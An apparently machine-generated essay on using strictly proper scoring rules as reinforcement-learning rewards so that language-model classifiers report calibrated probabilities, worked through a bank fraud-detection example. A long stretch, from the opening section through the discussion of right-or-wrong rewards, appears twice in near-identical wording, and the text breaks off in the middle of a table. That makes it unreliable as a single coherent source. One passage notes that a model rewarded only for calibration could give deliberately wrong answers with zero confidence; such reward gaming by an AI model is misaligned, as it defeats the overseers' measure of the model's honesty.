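# Strictly proper rewards and honest probabilities in language-model classifiers trained with reinforcement learning

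## Honest probability reports and the argument for training them by reward

A language-model classifier is a language model that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of labels, often after writing out some reasoning. It can also state the probability that its label is correct, which is called its report. Some developers now train the report by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model according to a numerical reward for each output. If the reward is a strictly proper scoring rule, its expected value is highest only when the report equals the true probability. The argument for this kind of training is that the trained classifier will therefore report honestly.

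*Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026) recounts that much of the theory of scoring rules developed around weather forecasts and prediction markets, where the aim was to get forecasters to reveal what they really believed. Machine learning also uses these rules to fit models to data. That is a different purpose, and the difference limits what "honest" can mean for a trained classifier.

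### A classifier for fraudulent messages

Suppose a bank asks a language model whether a text message asking a customer to pay a small customs fee for a parcel is fraudulent. The model writes a few lines about the link and the sender, gives the label "fraud", and reports a probability of 0.7. Let q be the reported probability and p the true probability of the event the bank will score, which here is that the message is fraudulent.

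A value of p = 0.7 means that 70% of the messages that look like this one to the classifier are frauds. The message itself already either is a fraud or isn't, but the classifier can be uncertain which. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, where they train a model to state confidence in its answers. They note that once the model has answered, the objective probability that the answer is right is 0 or 1, but a predictor with limited information or computing power can still be uncertain.

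The bank wants the probability so that it can decide what to do with each message. It might block a message above 0.95, deliver one below 0.1, and pass the rest to a person. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, by Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, gives the same reason for wanting reliable confidence, which is that downstream software has to decide when to trust the model and when to fall back on something else. Older text classifiers could also supply probabilities, but *LLM-as-Jev* (2026) points out that models such as BERT, a language model from 2018, needed a dedicated output layer and supervised training for each fixed set of labels. A general language model can take a new question and new labels in its prompt.

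In September 2026 the start-up TypeSafe released Jev, a commercial model that returns choices, scores and yes/no probabilities instead of text. In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, TypeSafe's founder, Almeida (2026), describes a training method called Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions and promises "epistemically honest probabilities". This is the company's own claim, and according to *Narrow Decision Models* (2026), the training details are not public.

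### How a reward changes the classifier

In reinforcement learning, the classifier is called a *policy*. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every text it might produce. A *rollout* is one complete text sampled from the policy, which here contains the reasoning, the label and the number. The *reward* is the score given to that rollout. The goal of training is to maximise the expected reward, which *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) writes as an average over the prompts in the dataset and the outputs the policy samples for them.

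A *policy-gradient update* raises that average by sampling rollouts, computing their rewards, and changing the model's parameters so that rollouts with high rewards become more likely and those with low rewards less likely. Each rollout y for a prompt x contributes (R − b) · ∇ log π(y | x) to the update, where R is its reward, π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gave it, and b is a baseline. The baseline matters because rewards mean little in absolute terms. *Reinforcement Learning of Large Language Models for Interpretable Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2026) gives the example of several rollouts that all earn positive rewards, where the useful information is which ones did better than expected. One common baseline is the mean reward of several rollouts for the same input. *SAFE-QAQ* (2026), a system that looks for fraud in recorded speech, likewise samples a group of reasoned responses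 to each recording and ranks them against one another.

In one such comparison for the parcel message, the fraud probabilities reported in four rollouts are 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2. The reward is the Brier score, defined here as the negative squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome (1 for fraud, 0 for genuine). The table shows R − b, each rollout's reward minus the mean reward of the four.

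| Report q | If the message is a fraud | If it is genuine | Average when p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.215 | −0.385 | +0.035 |
| 0.7 | +0.135 | −0.065 | +0.075 |
| 0.6 | +0.065 | +0.065 | +0.065 |
| 0.2 | −0.415 | +0.385 | −0.175 |

A single fraudulent message pushes the classifier most strongly toward reporting 0.9, the highest probability available. A report of 0.7 earns the highest average reward only over many similar messages, 30% of them genuine. Training therefore favors honest reports only on average, and any single update can move the classifier away from them.

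Ordinary supervised training can minimise a scoring rule directly if the bank knows the right label for every training message and the model outputs a probability directly. *Narrow Decision Models* used this method because it reaches the same optimum as reinforcement learning without the noise of sampling. Sampling is worthwhile when the bank sees only the result of the action it took. If it sends a message to one department, it learns whether that department was right, but never which other one would have been. Sampling is also hard to avoid when the model reports its probability as a number at the end of written reasoning, because no direct gradient passes through sampled text (*Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, 2026). In either case the problem is simpler than most reinforcement learning. *Qwen-Audio-Jev* (2026) treats each classification as a one-step bandit problem, with one decision, one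 reward and no later moves to plan for.

### Three meanings of an honest report

A report can be honest in the sense that its probabilities match observed frequencies over many cases, a property called *calibration*. *Jev can't be calibrated* (Molas, 2026) gives the example of spam: of the emails to which a model gives a spam probability of 0.7, about 70% should turn out to be spam. Calibration is a modest standard. If 40% of the bank's suspicious messages are frauds, a classifier that reports 0.4 for every one of them is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling which messages are frauds. *Calibrated Games*, a set of lecture notes on forecasting, argues that a forecaster can even produce excellent-looking forecasts by strategic accounting, without the deep knowledge of the world that we tend to credit good forecasters with.

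In a more demanding sense, a report is honest if it matches the probability given the information the model has. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains language-model agents to forecast events, distinguishes two kinds of error. Suppose the bank's files would show that the parcel message came from a known fraudster, so that the probability given everything on file is 0.95. The classifier sees only the text, which makes the probability 0.7, and it reports 0.8. *AlphaBet* calls the 0.25 between 0.95 and 0.7 an information gap and the 0.1 between 0.7 and 0.8 a reporting gap. A scoring rule makes 0.7 the best report given the text alone, but it can't supply the missing file. A classifier that is honest in this sense is automatically calibrated, but a calibrated classifier need not be honest, as the one that always reports 0.4 shows.

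Honesty in the everyday sense is different again, and means saying what one thinks. For a language model, that would mean that its report matches what it internally represents. There is some reason to treat this sense separately, because a model's report can differ from its internal state. In their survey of earlier work, Damani and colleagues cite Azaria and Mitchell, who trained a classifier on a model's hidden activations to detect whether statements were true, and Orgad and colleagues, who found signals of truthfulness inside models beyond what appeared in the output.

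A scoring reward acts directly only on the frequency and information senses, because it depends only on the stated number and the label. The classical theory is about belief. In the version given by *Proper Scoring Rules*, a page of study notes, Babur believes that an event has probability p and is tempted to announce something else, but expects his best score from announcing p. He calculates that expectation from his own belief, whereas the reward in training depends on actual outcomes. Suppose some internal state of the fraud classifier encodes 0.9 for messages of which 70% are frauds. Over many such messages, the average Brier score is −0.25 for reporting 0.9 and −0.21 for reporting 0.7, so the updates favour 0.7 whatever the internal state encodes. Training might well bring the internal state into line too, since the model has to produce the report from something inside it.

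### Measuring calibration and discrimination

Researchers usually measure calibration by *expected calibration error* (ECE), where zero is a perfect score. They sort the reports into bins, find the gap between the average report and the observed frequency in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of cases. Damani and colleagues use ten bins, and their reports give the probability that the model's answer is correct, so their ECE compares stated confidence with accuracy.

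ECE can't detect the useless classifier that reports 0.4 every time, so researchers also use *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher report than a randomly chosen negative one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 means the reports don't separate positive cases from negative ones at all, and 1 means they separate them perfectly.

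Suppose a bank is checking 100 messages for fraud. Fifty contain a suspicious link, and 35 of those are frauds. The other fifty contain none, and 5 of them are frauds. Three classifiers report the probabilities of fraud below, and the bank labels a message "fraud" if its reported probability is above 0.5.

| Classifier | Report with link | Report without link | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Mean Brier score |
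|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 0.70 | 0.10 | 80% | 0 | 0.81 | −0.150 |
| Overconfident | 0.99 | 0.01 | 80% | 0.19 | 0.81 | −0.196 |
| Constant | 0.40 | 0.40 | 60% | 0 | 0.50 | −0.240 |

ECE doesn't distinguish the informed classifier from the constant one, and AUROC doesn't distinguish it from the overconfident one. The Brier score ranks the informed classifier above both. *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* cites the classical result that explains why, which is that any proper score splits into a calibration term, a sharpness term and a constant. The sharpness term rewards reports that separate cases from one another.

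Real evaluations have the same problem. Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* that OpenAI's model o3 had a much lower calibration error than its predecessor o1 on a very hard exam, 34% against 83%. When they replaced o3's stated confidences with random numbers, the error was 36%. o3's confidences were spread almost evenly, and on an exam where models mostly fail, lower confidence alone reduces the error.

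ECE also depends on how the evaluator groups the data. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.028 for Jev when it pools 279,925 answers from 22 multiple-choice datasets, and 0.074 when it averages over 33 datasets that also include yes/no questions. The two figures aren't directly comparable because they cover different questions. But pooling alone can lower ECE, since overconfidence on one dataset cancels underconfidence on another when both fall into the same bin. A bank that receives one kind of message should therefore look at the ECE for its own messages.

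### Why a right-or-wrong reward does not train the report

The standard reward for reasoning models pays 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training on rewards of this checkable kind goes by the name *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR. Apply it to the parcel message. The classifier answers "fraud", which is right with probability p = 0.7, and states some confidence q. Its expected reward is

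0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7,

and q does not appear in it. A classifier that writes 0.7 earns exactly what it would earn by writing 0.99 or 0.01. Nothing in the reward corrects a wrong q or holds a right one in place while training changes the rest of the model.

The problem is worse when the reported probability is the one with which the classifier samples its label, because the reward then encourages overconfidence. *SanSi* (2026), a paper on a small decision model, points out that the expected reward is largest when one option gets all the probability. Suppose the probability of fraud is 0.7, and the classifier says "fraud" with probability q and "genuine" otherwise. Its expected reward is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q, which is largest at q = 1.

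In experiments, a correctness reward consistently leaves confidence too high, but the usual summary, that it worsens calibration, is slightly too strong. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, on mathematics problems with a correctness reward. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its calibration got worse. Damani and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen model in the same way on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several paragraphs, and asked for a confidence only at test time. MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, the university's account of the work, describes ordinary training as actively degrading calibration. That was true on new kinds of question, where ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46, but on HotpotQA itself ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37.

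I would not read that fall as better reporting. Accuracy had risen from 39.7% to 63.0%, AUROC was 0.50, and a model with 63% accuracy would get 0.37 by claiming certainty every time.

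## Honest probability reports and the argument for training them by reward

A language-model classifier is a language model that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of labels, often after writing out some reasoning. It can also report how probable it is that its label is correct. Some developers now train this report by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model according to a numerical reward for each output. If the reward is a strictly proper scoring rule, its expected value is highest only when the reported probability equals the true one. The argument for this training is that the classifier will therefore learn to report honestly.

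According to *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026), much of the theory of scoring rules developed around weather forecasts and prediction markets, where the aim was to get forecasters to reveal their true beliefs. Machine learning also uses these rules to fit models to data. Fitting a model is different from eliciting a belief, and that difference limits what "honest" can mean for a trained classifier.

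### A classifier for fraudulent messages

Suppose a bank asks a language model whether a text message sent to a customer is fraudulent. The message demands a small customs fee for a parcel. The model writes a few lines about the link and the sender, labels the message "fraud", and reports a probability of 0.7. Let q be the reported probability and p the true probability of the event the bank will score, which here is that the message is fraudulent.

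A value of p = 0.7 means that 70% of the messages that the classifier can't tell apart from this one are frauds. The message itself either is a fraud or isn't, but the classifier can still be uncertain about it. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about training a model to state confidence in its answers. It notes that once the model has answered, the objective probability that the answer is right is 0 or 1, but a predictor with limited information or computing power can still be uncertain.

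The bank wants a probability so that it can decide how to handle each message. It might block a message above 0.95, deliver one below 0.1, and pass the rest to a person. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues write that reliable confidence matters because a downstream system has to decide when to trust the model and when to fall back on something else. Older text classifiers could supply probabilities too, but *LLM-as-Jev* (2026) points out that earlier language models such as BERT needed a dedicated output layer and supervised training for each fixed set of labels. A general language model can take a new question and new labels in its prompt.

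In September 2026 the start-up TypeSafe released Jev, a classifier of this kind that returns a choice, a score or a yes/no probability instead of text. In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, TypeSafe's founder, Almeida (2026), describes a training method named Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions and promises "epistemically honest probabilities". That is the company's own claim, and *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) notes that the details of the training are not public.

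### How a reward changes the classifier

In reinforcement learning, the classifier is called a *policy*, which assigns a probability to every text it might produce in response to a prompt. A *rollout* is one complete text sampled from the policy, here the reasoning, the label and the number. The *reward* is the score given to that rollout. Training adjusts the policy to maximise the expected reward, which *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) writes as an average over the prompts in the dataset and the outputs the policy samples for them.

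A *policy-gradient update* raises that average by sampling rollouts, computing their rewards, and changing the model's parameters so that rollouts with high rewards become more likely and those with low rewards less likely. Each rollout y for a prompt x contributes (R − b) · ∇ log π(y | x) to the update, where R is its reward, π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gave it, and b is a baseline. The baseline matters because rewards mean little in absolute terms. *Reinforcement Learning of Large Language Models for Interpretable Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2026) gives the example of several rollouts that all earn positive rewards, where the useful information is which of them did better than expected. One common baseline is the mean reward of several rollouts for the same input. *SAFE-QAQ* (2026), a system that looks for fraud in audio and text, samples several reasoned responses to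 each input and scores them against one another.

In one such comparison, four rollouts for the parcel message give fraud probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2. The reward is the Brier score, written as the negative of the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome (1 for fraud, 0 for genuine). The table gives R − b, where R is a rollout's reward and b is the mean reward of the four.

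| Report q | If the message is a fraud | If it is genuine | Average when p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.215 | −0.385 | +0.035 |
| 0.7 | +0.135 | −0.065 | +0.075 |
| 0.6 | +0.065 | +0.065 | +0.065 |
| 0.2 | −0.415 | +0.385 | −0.175 |

For a single fraudulent message, the classifier earns the most reward by reporting 0.9, the highest probability available. Over many similar messages, 30% of them genuine, reporting 0.7 earns the highest average reward. Training therefore favors honest reports only on average, and any one update can move the classifier away from the honest probability.

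Supervised training can also optimise a scoring rule, provided the bank knows the right label for every training message and the model outputs a probability directly. *Narrow Decision Models* uses this method because it reaches the same optimum without the noise of sampling. Sampling is useful when the bank sees only the result of the action it took. If it sends a message to one department, it learns whether that department was right, but not which other one would have been. Sampling is also hard to avoid when the model reports its probability as a number at the end of written reasoning, since, as *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) explains, no direct gradient passes through sampled text. Even so, the problem is simpler than most reinforcement learning. *Qwen-Audio-Jev* (2026) treats each classification as a one-step bandit problem, with one decision, one reward and no later moves to plan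 for.

### Three meanings of an honest report

Probability reports can be honest in the sense that they match observed frequencies over many cases, a property called *calibration*. Molas (2026), in *Jev can't be calibrated*, explains this with spam: of the emails to which a model gives a spam probability of 0.7, about 70% should be spam. A calibrated classifier can still be useless, however. If 40% of the messages that reach a classifier are frauds, it can be perfectly calibrated by reporting 0.4 for every message. *Calibrated Games*, a set of lecture notes on forecasting, argues that a forecaster can even produce excellent forecasts by strategic accounting, without the deep knowledge of the world that we tend to attribute to good forecasters.

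In a more demanding sense, a report is honest if it matches the probability given the information the model has. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains language-model agents to forecast events, distinguishes two kinds of error. Suppose the bank's files would show that the parcel message came from a known fraudster, so that the probability given everything on file is 0.95. The classifier sees only the text, on which the probability is 0.7, and it reports 0.8. *AlphaBet* calls the 0.25 difference between 0.95 and 0.7 an information gap and the 0.1 difference between 0.7 and 0.8 a reporting gap. A scoring rule makes 0.7 the best report given the text alone, but it can't give the classifier the information in the files. A classifier that is honest in this sense is also calibrated, but the converse is false, as the classifier that always reports 0.4 shows.

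In everyday use, honesty also means saying what one thinks. A language model would be honest in this sense if its report matched what it internally represents. There is some reason to treat this as a separate matter, because a model's internal state and its report can differ. Damani and colleagues cite Azaria and Mitchell, who trained a classifier on a model's hidden activations to detect whether statements were true, and Orgad and colleagues, who found signals of truthfulness inside models beyond what appeared in the output.

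A scoring reward directly trains a classifier only to match frequencies and to use the available information. The classical theory is about belief. *Proper Scoring Rules*, a page of study notes, gives the example of Babur, who believes that an event has probability p and is tempted to announce something else, but calculates from his own belief that he can expect his best score by announcing p. In training, actual outcomes take the place of the belief, and the reward depends only on the stated number and the label. Suppose some internal state of the fraud classifier encodes 0.9 for messages of which 70% are frauds. Over many such messages, the average Brier score is −0.25 for reporting 0.9 and −0.21 for reporting 0.7, so the updates favour 0.7, whatever the internal state encodes. Training might well bring the internal state into line too, since the model produces its report from its internal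 states.

### Measuring calibration and discrimination

Researchers usually measure calibration by *expected calibration error* (ECE). They sort the reports into bins, find the gap between the average report and the observed frequency in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of cases. A perfect score is zero. Damani and colleagues use ten bins. The event they score is that the model's answer is correct, so they compare stated confidence with accuracy.

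ECE can't detect the useless classifier that reports 0.4 every time, so researchers also measure *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher report than a randomly chosen negative one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 means that the reports don't separate positive from negative cases, and 1 means that they separate them perfectly.

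In an example set of 100 messages, 50 contain a suspicious link, and 35 of those are frauds. Of the 50 without one, 5 are frauds. The three classifiers below each report a probability of fraud for every message, and the bank counts a report above 0.5 as the label "fraud".

| Classifier | Report with link | Report without link | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
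| Informed | 0.70 | 0.10 | 80% | 0 | 0.81 | −0.150 |
| Overconfident | 0.99 | 0.01 | 80% | 0.19 | 0.81 | −0.196 |
| Constant | 0.40 | 0.40 | 60% | 0 | 0.50 | −0.240 |

The informed classifier has the same ECE as the constant one and the same AUROC as the overconfident one, but it has a better Brier score than either. The general reason is that any proper score splits into a calibration term, a sharpness term and a constant, a classical result cited in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Sharpness is roughly how far the reports separate cases from one another.

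Real evaluations have the same problem. Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, found that OpenAI's o3 had a much lower calibration error than the earlier o1 on a very hard exam, 34% against 83%. When they replaced o3's stated confidences with random numbers, the error was 36%. o3 had spread its confidences almost evenly, and on an exam where models mostly fail, lower confidence is enough to reduce calibration error.

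ECE also depends on how the evaluator groups the data. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.028 for Jev on 279,925 pooled answers from 22 multiple-choice datasets, and an average ECE of 0.074 over 33 datasets that also include yes/no questions. The two figures cover different questions, so they aren't directly comparable, but pooling by itself can lower ECE because overconfidence on one dataset cancels underconfidence on another when both fall into the same bin. For a bank that sees one kind of message, the relevant figure is the ECE on its own messages.

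### Why a right-or-wrong reward does not train the report

The standard reward for reasoning models pays 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training on checkable rewards of this kind goes by the name *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR. Apply it to the parcel message. The classifier answers "fraud", which is right with probability p = 0.7, and states some confidence q. Its expected reward is

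0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7,

and q does not appear in it. A classifier that writes 0.7 earns exactly what it would earn by writing 0.99 or 0.01. Nothing in the reward corrects a wrong q, or holds a right one in place while training changes the rest of the model.

The problem is worse when the reported probability is the one with which the classifier samples its label. *SanSi* (2026), a paper on another decision model, points out that the expected reward is then highest when one option has all the probability. If the classifier outputs "fraud" with probability q and "genuine" otherwise, its expected reward is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q, which is highest at q = 1, so the reward encourages overconfidence.

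Experiments show that a correctness reward leaves confidence too high, but the usual summary, that it makes calibration worse, is a bit too strong. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, with a correctness reward. The model's average confidence on competition mathematics rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its calibration got worse. Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several paragraphs, and asked for a confidence only at test time. ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37 on HotpotQA but rose from 0.40 to 0.46 on new kinds of question. MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, the university's account of the work, describes ordinary training as actively degrading calibration, which fits only the results on new kinds of question.

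Probably none of that fall in ECE came from better reporting. Accuracy had risen from 39.7% to 63.0%, AUROC was 0.50, and a model with 63% accuracy would get an ECE of 0.37 by claiming certainty every time.

### The argument in six premises

The obvious remedy is to include q in the reward and score it with a proper scoring rule. Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) accept in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting* that this can work in principle, because a proper score needs only outcomes and the true probability optimises its expected value. But they report that in practice the training degrades calibration. Rewarding forecasts against the realised outcome failed in their own test case, which was predicting the chance that a team wins an American football game in progress.

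Training can go wrong even if the theorem about scoring rules is true, because the argument for training by reward needs more than the theorem. The argument has six premises. If they all hold, the fraud classifier will report something close to the probability of fraud given its input.

1. The score is strictly proper. For every value of p, the report that earns most on average is p itself, and no other report ties with it. Accuracy fails this test because, as *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (2026) notes, it depends only on the predicted label.

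2. The other terms in the reward do not move the optimum. Rewards in use often pay for several things at once: the spam classifier in *Xuanwu* (2026) earns reward for the right class, the right format and the correct reading of text in images. Dropping every term but the score is no escape. Damani and colleagues warn that a model paid only for calibration may give deliberately wrong answers with zero confidence, which earns a perfect score.

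3. The form of the report can carry the probability. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* observes that confidence written as text collapses in practice to a handful of distinct values. A classifier that never writes anything between 0.5 and 0.9 can't report 0.7.

4. The update follows the expected reward. In the table of four rollouts it did, because each entry was a plain difference from the mean. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used algorithm, also rescales the rewards within each group, and that can change how much a fraudulent case weighs against a genuine one.

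5. Training gets close to the optimum, and the result holds on new inputs. Molas doubts the second half of this for Jev. Two companies can define spam identically and receive different mail, yet the same email gets the same probability at both, so the reports may be calibrated for one company and not for the other.

6. The label is what we want to know, and the report does not change it. If the bank's "fraud" label records only whether a customer complained, the classifier learns the probability of a complaint. And if the bank blocks every message with a high report, no customer ever sees those messages or complains about them.

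## Why a strictly proper score makes the true probability the best report

The first premise is a piece of mathematics, and the usual scores satisfy it. Let S(q, 1) be what a report q earns if the parcel message is a fraud, and S(q, 0) what it earns if the message is genuine. If the true probability of fraud is p, the expected score of reporting q is

S(q; p) = p · S(q, 1) + (1 − p) · S(q, 0).

A scoring rule is *proper* if, for every p, no report has a higher expected score than p. It is *strictly proper*, as the first premise requires, if no other report ties with p. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, classify the ordinary accuracy reward, which they call the zero-one score, as proper. But it isn't strictly proper, because the honest report ties with every other report that favours the same label.

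Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier with the first attempt, in 1950, at a rule that a dishonest forecaster couldn't "play", and McCarthy with the first clear statement of the condition, in 1956. Machine-learning papers usually reverse the sign and call the score a proper *loss*, which training should minimize. Multiplying a score by a positive constant, or adding an amount that depends only on the outcome, doesn't change the best report.

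### The Brier, log and spherical scores

The Brier score pays −(1 − q)² for a fraudulent message and −q² for a genuine one. Its expected value is

−p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = −p(1 − p) − (q − p)²,

as multiplying out both sides confirms. Only the last term contains q. It is zero at q = p and negative everywhere else, which proves strict propriety. For p = 0.7 the first term is −0.21, and no choice of report can improve it. Reporting 0.9 costs another 0.04 and reporting 1 costs another 0.09.

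The proof depends on squaring the difference between report and outcome. If the bank used minus the absolute difference as the reward instead, the expected score at p = 0.7 would be −0.7 + 0.4q, which is highest at q = 1 rather than at the true probability. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, note that a similar published reward, minus the absolute difference between a smoothed measure of accuracy and the stated confidence, isn't a proper score.

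The log score pays ln q for a fraud and ln(1 − q) for a genuine message. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, train language models on this score and give the standard proof by calculus. The expected score is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), and its slope in q is

p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q),

which is zero only at q = p. The second derivative is negative everywhere between 0 and 1, so this point is the maximum. (If p is exactly 0 or 1, the expected score just rises all the way to the matching end.)

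The spherical score divides the probability given to the actual outcome by the Euclidean length of the vector of reported probabilities, so reporting a fraud probability of q scores q/√(q² + (1 − q)²) when the case is fraud. The next table compares expected scores at p = 0.7.

| Report q | Brier | Log | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.693 | 0.707 |
| 0.7 | −0.21 | −0.611 | 0.762 |
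| 0.8 | −0.22 | −0.639 | 0.752 |
| 0.9 | −0.25 | −0.765 | 0.729 |
| 1 | −0.30 | −∞ | 0.700 |

A report of 0.7 gets the best expected score under all three rules, but the rules rank wrong reports differently. Reports of 0.5 and 0.9 do equally badly under the Brier score, while 0.5 does better under the log score and 0.9 does better under the spherical score. Waghmare and Ziegel note more generally that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. The choice of score can therefore matter for a classifier that falls short of the optimum, though not for one that reaches it.

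With K labels the report is a list of probabilities q₁, …, q_K that sum to 1, and the truth is another such list, p₁, …, p_K. If label i turns out to be right, the three scores pay:

- Brier: −Σ(q_j − y_j)², where y_j is 1 for the right label and 0 for the others
- log: ln q_i
- spherical: q_i/√(Σq_j²)

The expected Brier score is −Σ(q_j − p_j)² plus a term without q, so the earlier proof carries over. With two labels, this version is twice the two-outcome score because it counts the same error once per label. For the log score, reporting q instead of p changes the expected score by Σp_j ln(q_j/p_j), summed over the labels with p_j above zero. Since ln x is at most x − 1, with equality only at x = 1, this change is at most Σ(q_j − p_j), which can't exceed zero. The change is therefore negative unless every q_j equals p_j.

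The log score depends only on the probability given to the correct label. Suppose the bank sorts messages into fraud, advertising and genuine requests, and a message is fraud. The reports (0.7, 0.3, 0) and (0.7, 0.15, 0.15) earn the same log score but different Brier scores, −0.18 and −0.135.

### Savage's representation

These scores are all instances of one construction, which goes back to McCarthy and to Savage (1971) and which Gneiting and Raftery prove in a rigorous form. Take any strictly convex function G on the interval from 0 to 1, that is, a curve that bends upward with no straight stretch. Then

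S(q, 1) = G(q) + (1 − q)G′(q) and S(q, 0) = G(q) − qG′(q)

is a strictly proper score. Here G′(q) is the slope of the curve at q, or any supporting slope if the curve has a kink there.

When the classifier reports a probability q, its score depends on the tangent to the curve G at q. It earns the tangent's height at probability 1 if the message is a fraud and its height at probability 0 if the message is genuine. Because the tangent is a straight line, the expected score is its height at the true probability p. A strictly convex curve lies above each of its tangents except at the point where they touch, so the expected score is at most G(p), and the classifier reaches that maximum only by reporting p.

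For the Brier score, G(q) = −q(1 − q). Its tangent at 0.9 has height −0.01 at q = 1 and −0.81 at q = 0, which are the two possible scores for a report of 0.9. The tangent's height at 0.7 is −0.25, the average score for that report when the true probability is 0.7. The log score comes from G(q) = q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q). The zero-one score comes from the larger of q and 1 − q, whose graph is two straight lines meeting at 0.5. All reports above 0.5 share one tangent, so they have the same average score.

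The converse also holds. For a fixed report, the expected score is a straight line in p. For a proper score, the best achievable expected score at each p is the highest of these lines, so it is a convex function of p. Every proper score therefore has this form, except irregular ones that give minus infinity even when the report didn't rule out the actual outcome.

The expected loss from misreporting is the vertical gap between the curve and the tangent:

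d(p, q) = G(p) − G(q) − G′(q)(p − q).

The expected score lost by reporting q when the true probability is p is a *Bregman divergence*, a measure of distance that need not be the same in both directions. For the Brier score it is (p − q)². For the log score it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure in information theory of how far one distribution is from another. Tan and colleagues call it the miscalibration penalty and ask whether it is larger for overconfidence or underconfidence. The Brier score penalises both equally. With the log score at p = 0.7, the penalty is 0.154 for reporting 0.9 and 0.082 for reporting 0.5.

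Gneiting and Raftery also describe a result of Schervish that connects the choice of score to decisions. Suppose blocking a message gains the bank 1 − t if it is a fraud and loses t if it is genuine, while delivering it gains nothing. Blocking then has a positive average gain when p is above the threshold t. If p is 0.7 and the classifier reports 0.9, a bank with a threshold of 0.8 blocks the message and loses 0.1 on average, while a bank with a threshold of 0.5 or 0.95 loses nothing from the error. Under mild conditions, a proper score is a weighted sum of such losses over all thresholds. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The log score gives a threshold t the weight 1/(t(1 − t)), which is 4 at 0.5 and about 21 at 0.95. A bank that blocks only above 0.95 has some reason to prefer the log score, because misreports lose it money only when the report and p fall on opposite sides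 of 0.95.

### What the score elicits

So far p has been a single number, but a classifier sees many different messages. Waghmare and Ziegel state the theorem for this case. A score is strictly proper exactly when, for any joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, the average score is highest if and only if the report for almost every input is the probability of the outcome given that input.

For a language model, the input is everything in its context when it writes the number, including the prompt and its reasoning so far. Bani-Harouni and colleagues make this explicit by having the model answer first, then holding the question and answer fixed and rewarding only the confidence that follows. The target is therefore the probability that this particular answer is right. If one rollout labels the parcel message "fraud" and another labels it "genuine", the honest confidences are 0.7 and 0.3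 respectively.

The case where both rollouts report the probability of fraud itself is less obvious. The reasoning adds no outside information, since the model produced it from the prompt. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) assumes this in its own setting, stating that, given the question, the true answer doesn't depend on the generated text. A reasoner with unlimited computing power would therefore have the same probability before and after writing the reasoning. A real model can still gain from reasoning, because it helps the model tell apart messages it would otherwise treat alike.

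Suppose 70% of the messages that resemble the parcel message at first glance are frauds. In 60% of these messages, the model spells out the web address and finds a misspelt company name, and 90% of those are frauds. In the other 40% it finds nothing wrong, and 40% of those are frauds. The best reports after the reasoning are 0.9 and 0.4, which give an average Brier score of −0.15, compared with −0.21 for always reporting 0.7. *AlphaBet* proves more generally that a forecaster's average shortfall is exactly the sum of its information gap and its reporting gap, provided that the score's corresponding divergence is used to measure both.

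### Calibration, informativeness and the base-rate forecaster

The split of a proper score into separate terms has a simple form for the Brier score. Let b be the overall frequency of fraud, or *base rate*, and let c be the frequency of fraud among the messages that receive a given report q. The average Brier score is then

−b(1 − b) + average of (c − b)² − average of (q − c)².

The first term depends only on the messages. The second term measures informativeness, or how far the classifier's groups differ from the base rate, and the third measures miscalibration. For any other proper score, that score's divergence replaces the squares. The formula accounts for the scores of the three classifiers introduced earlier.

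| Classifier | Base-rate term | Informativeness | Miscalibration | Mean Brier score |
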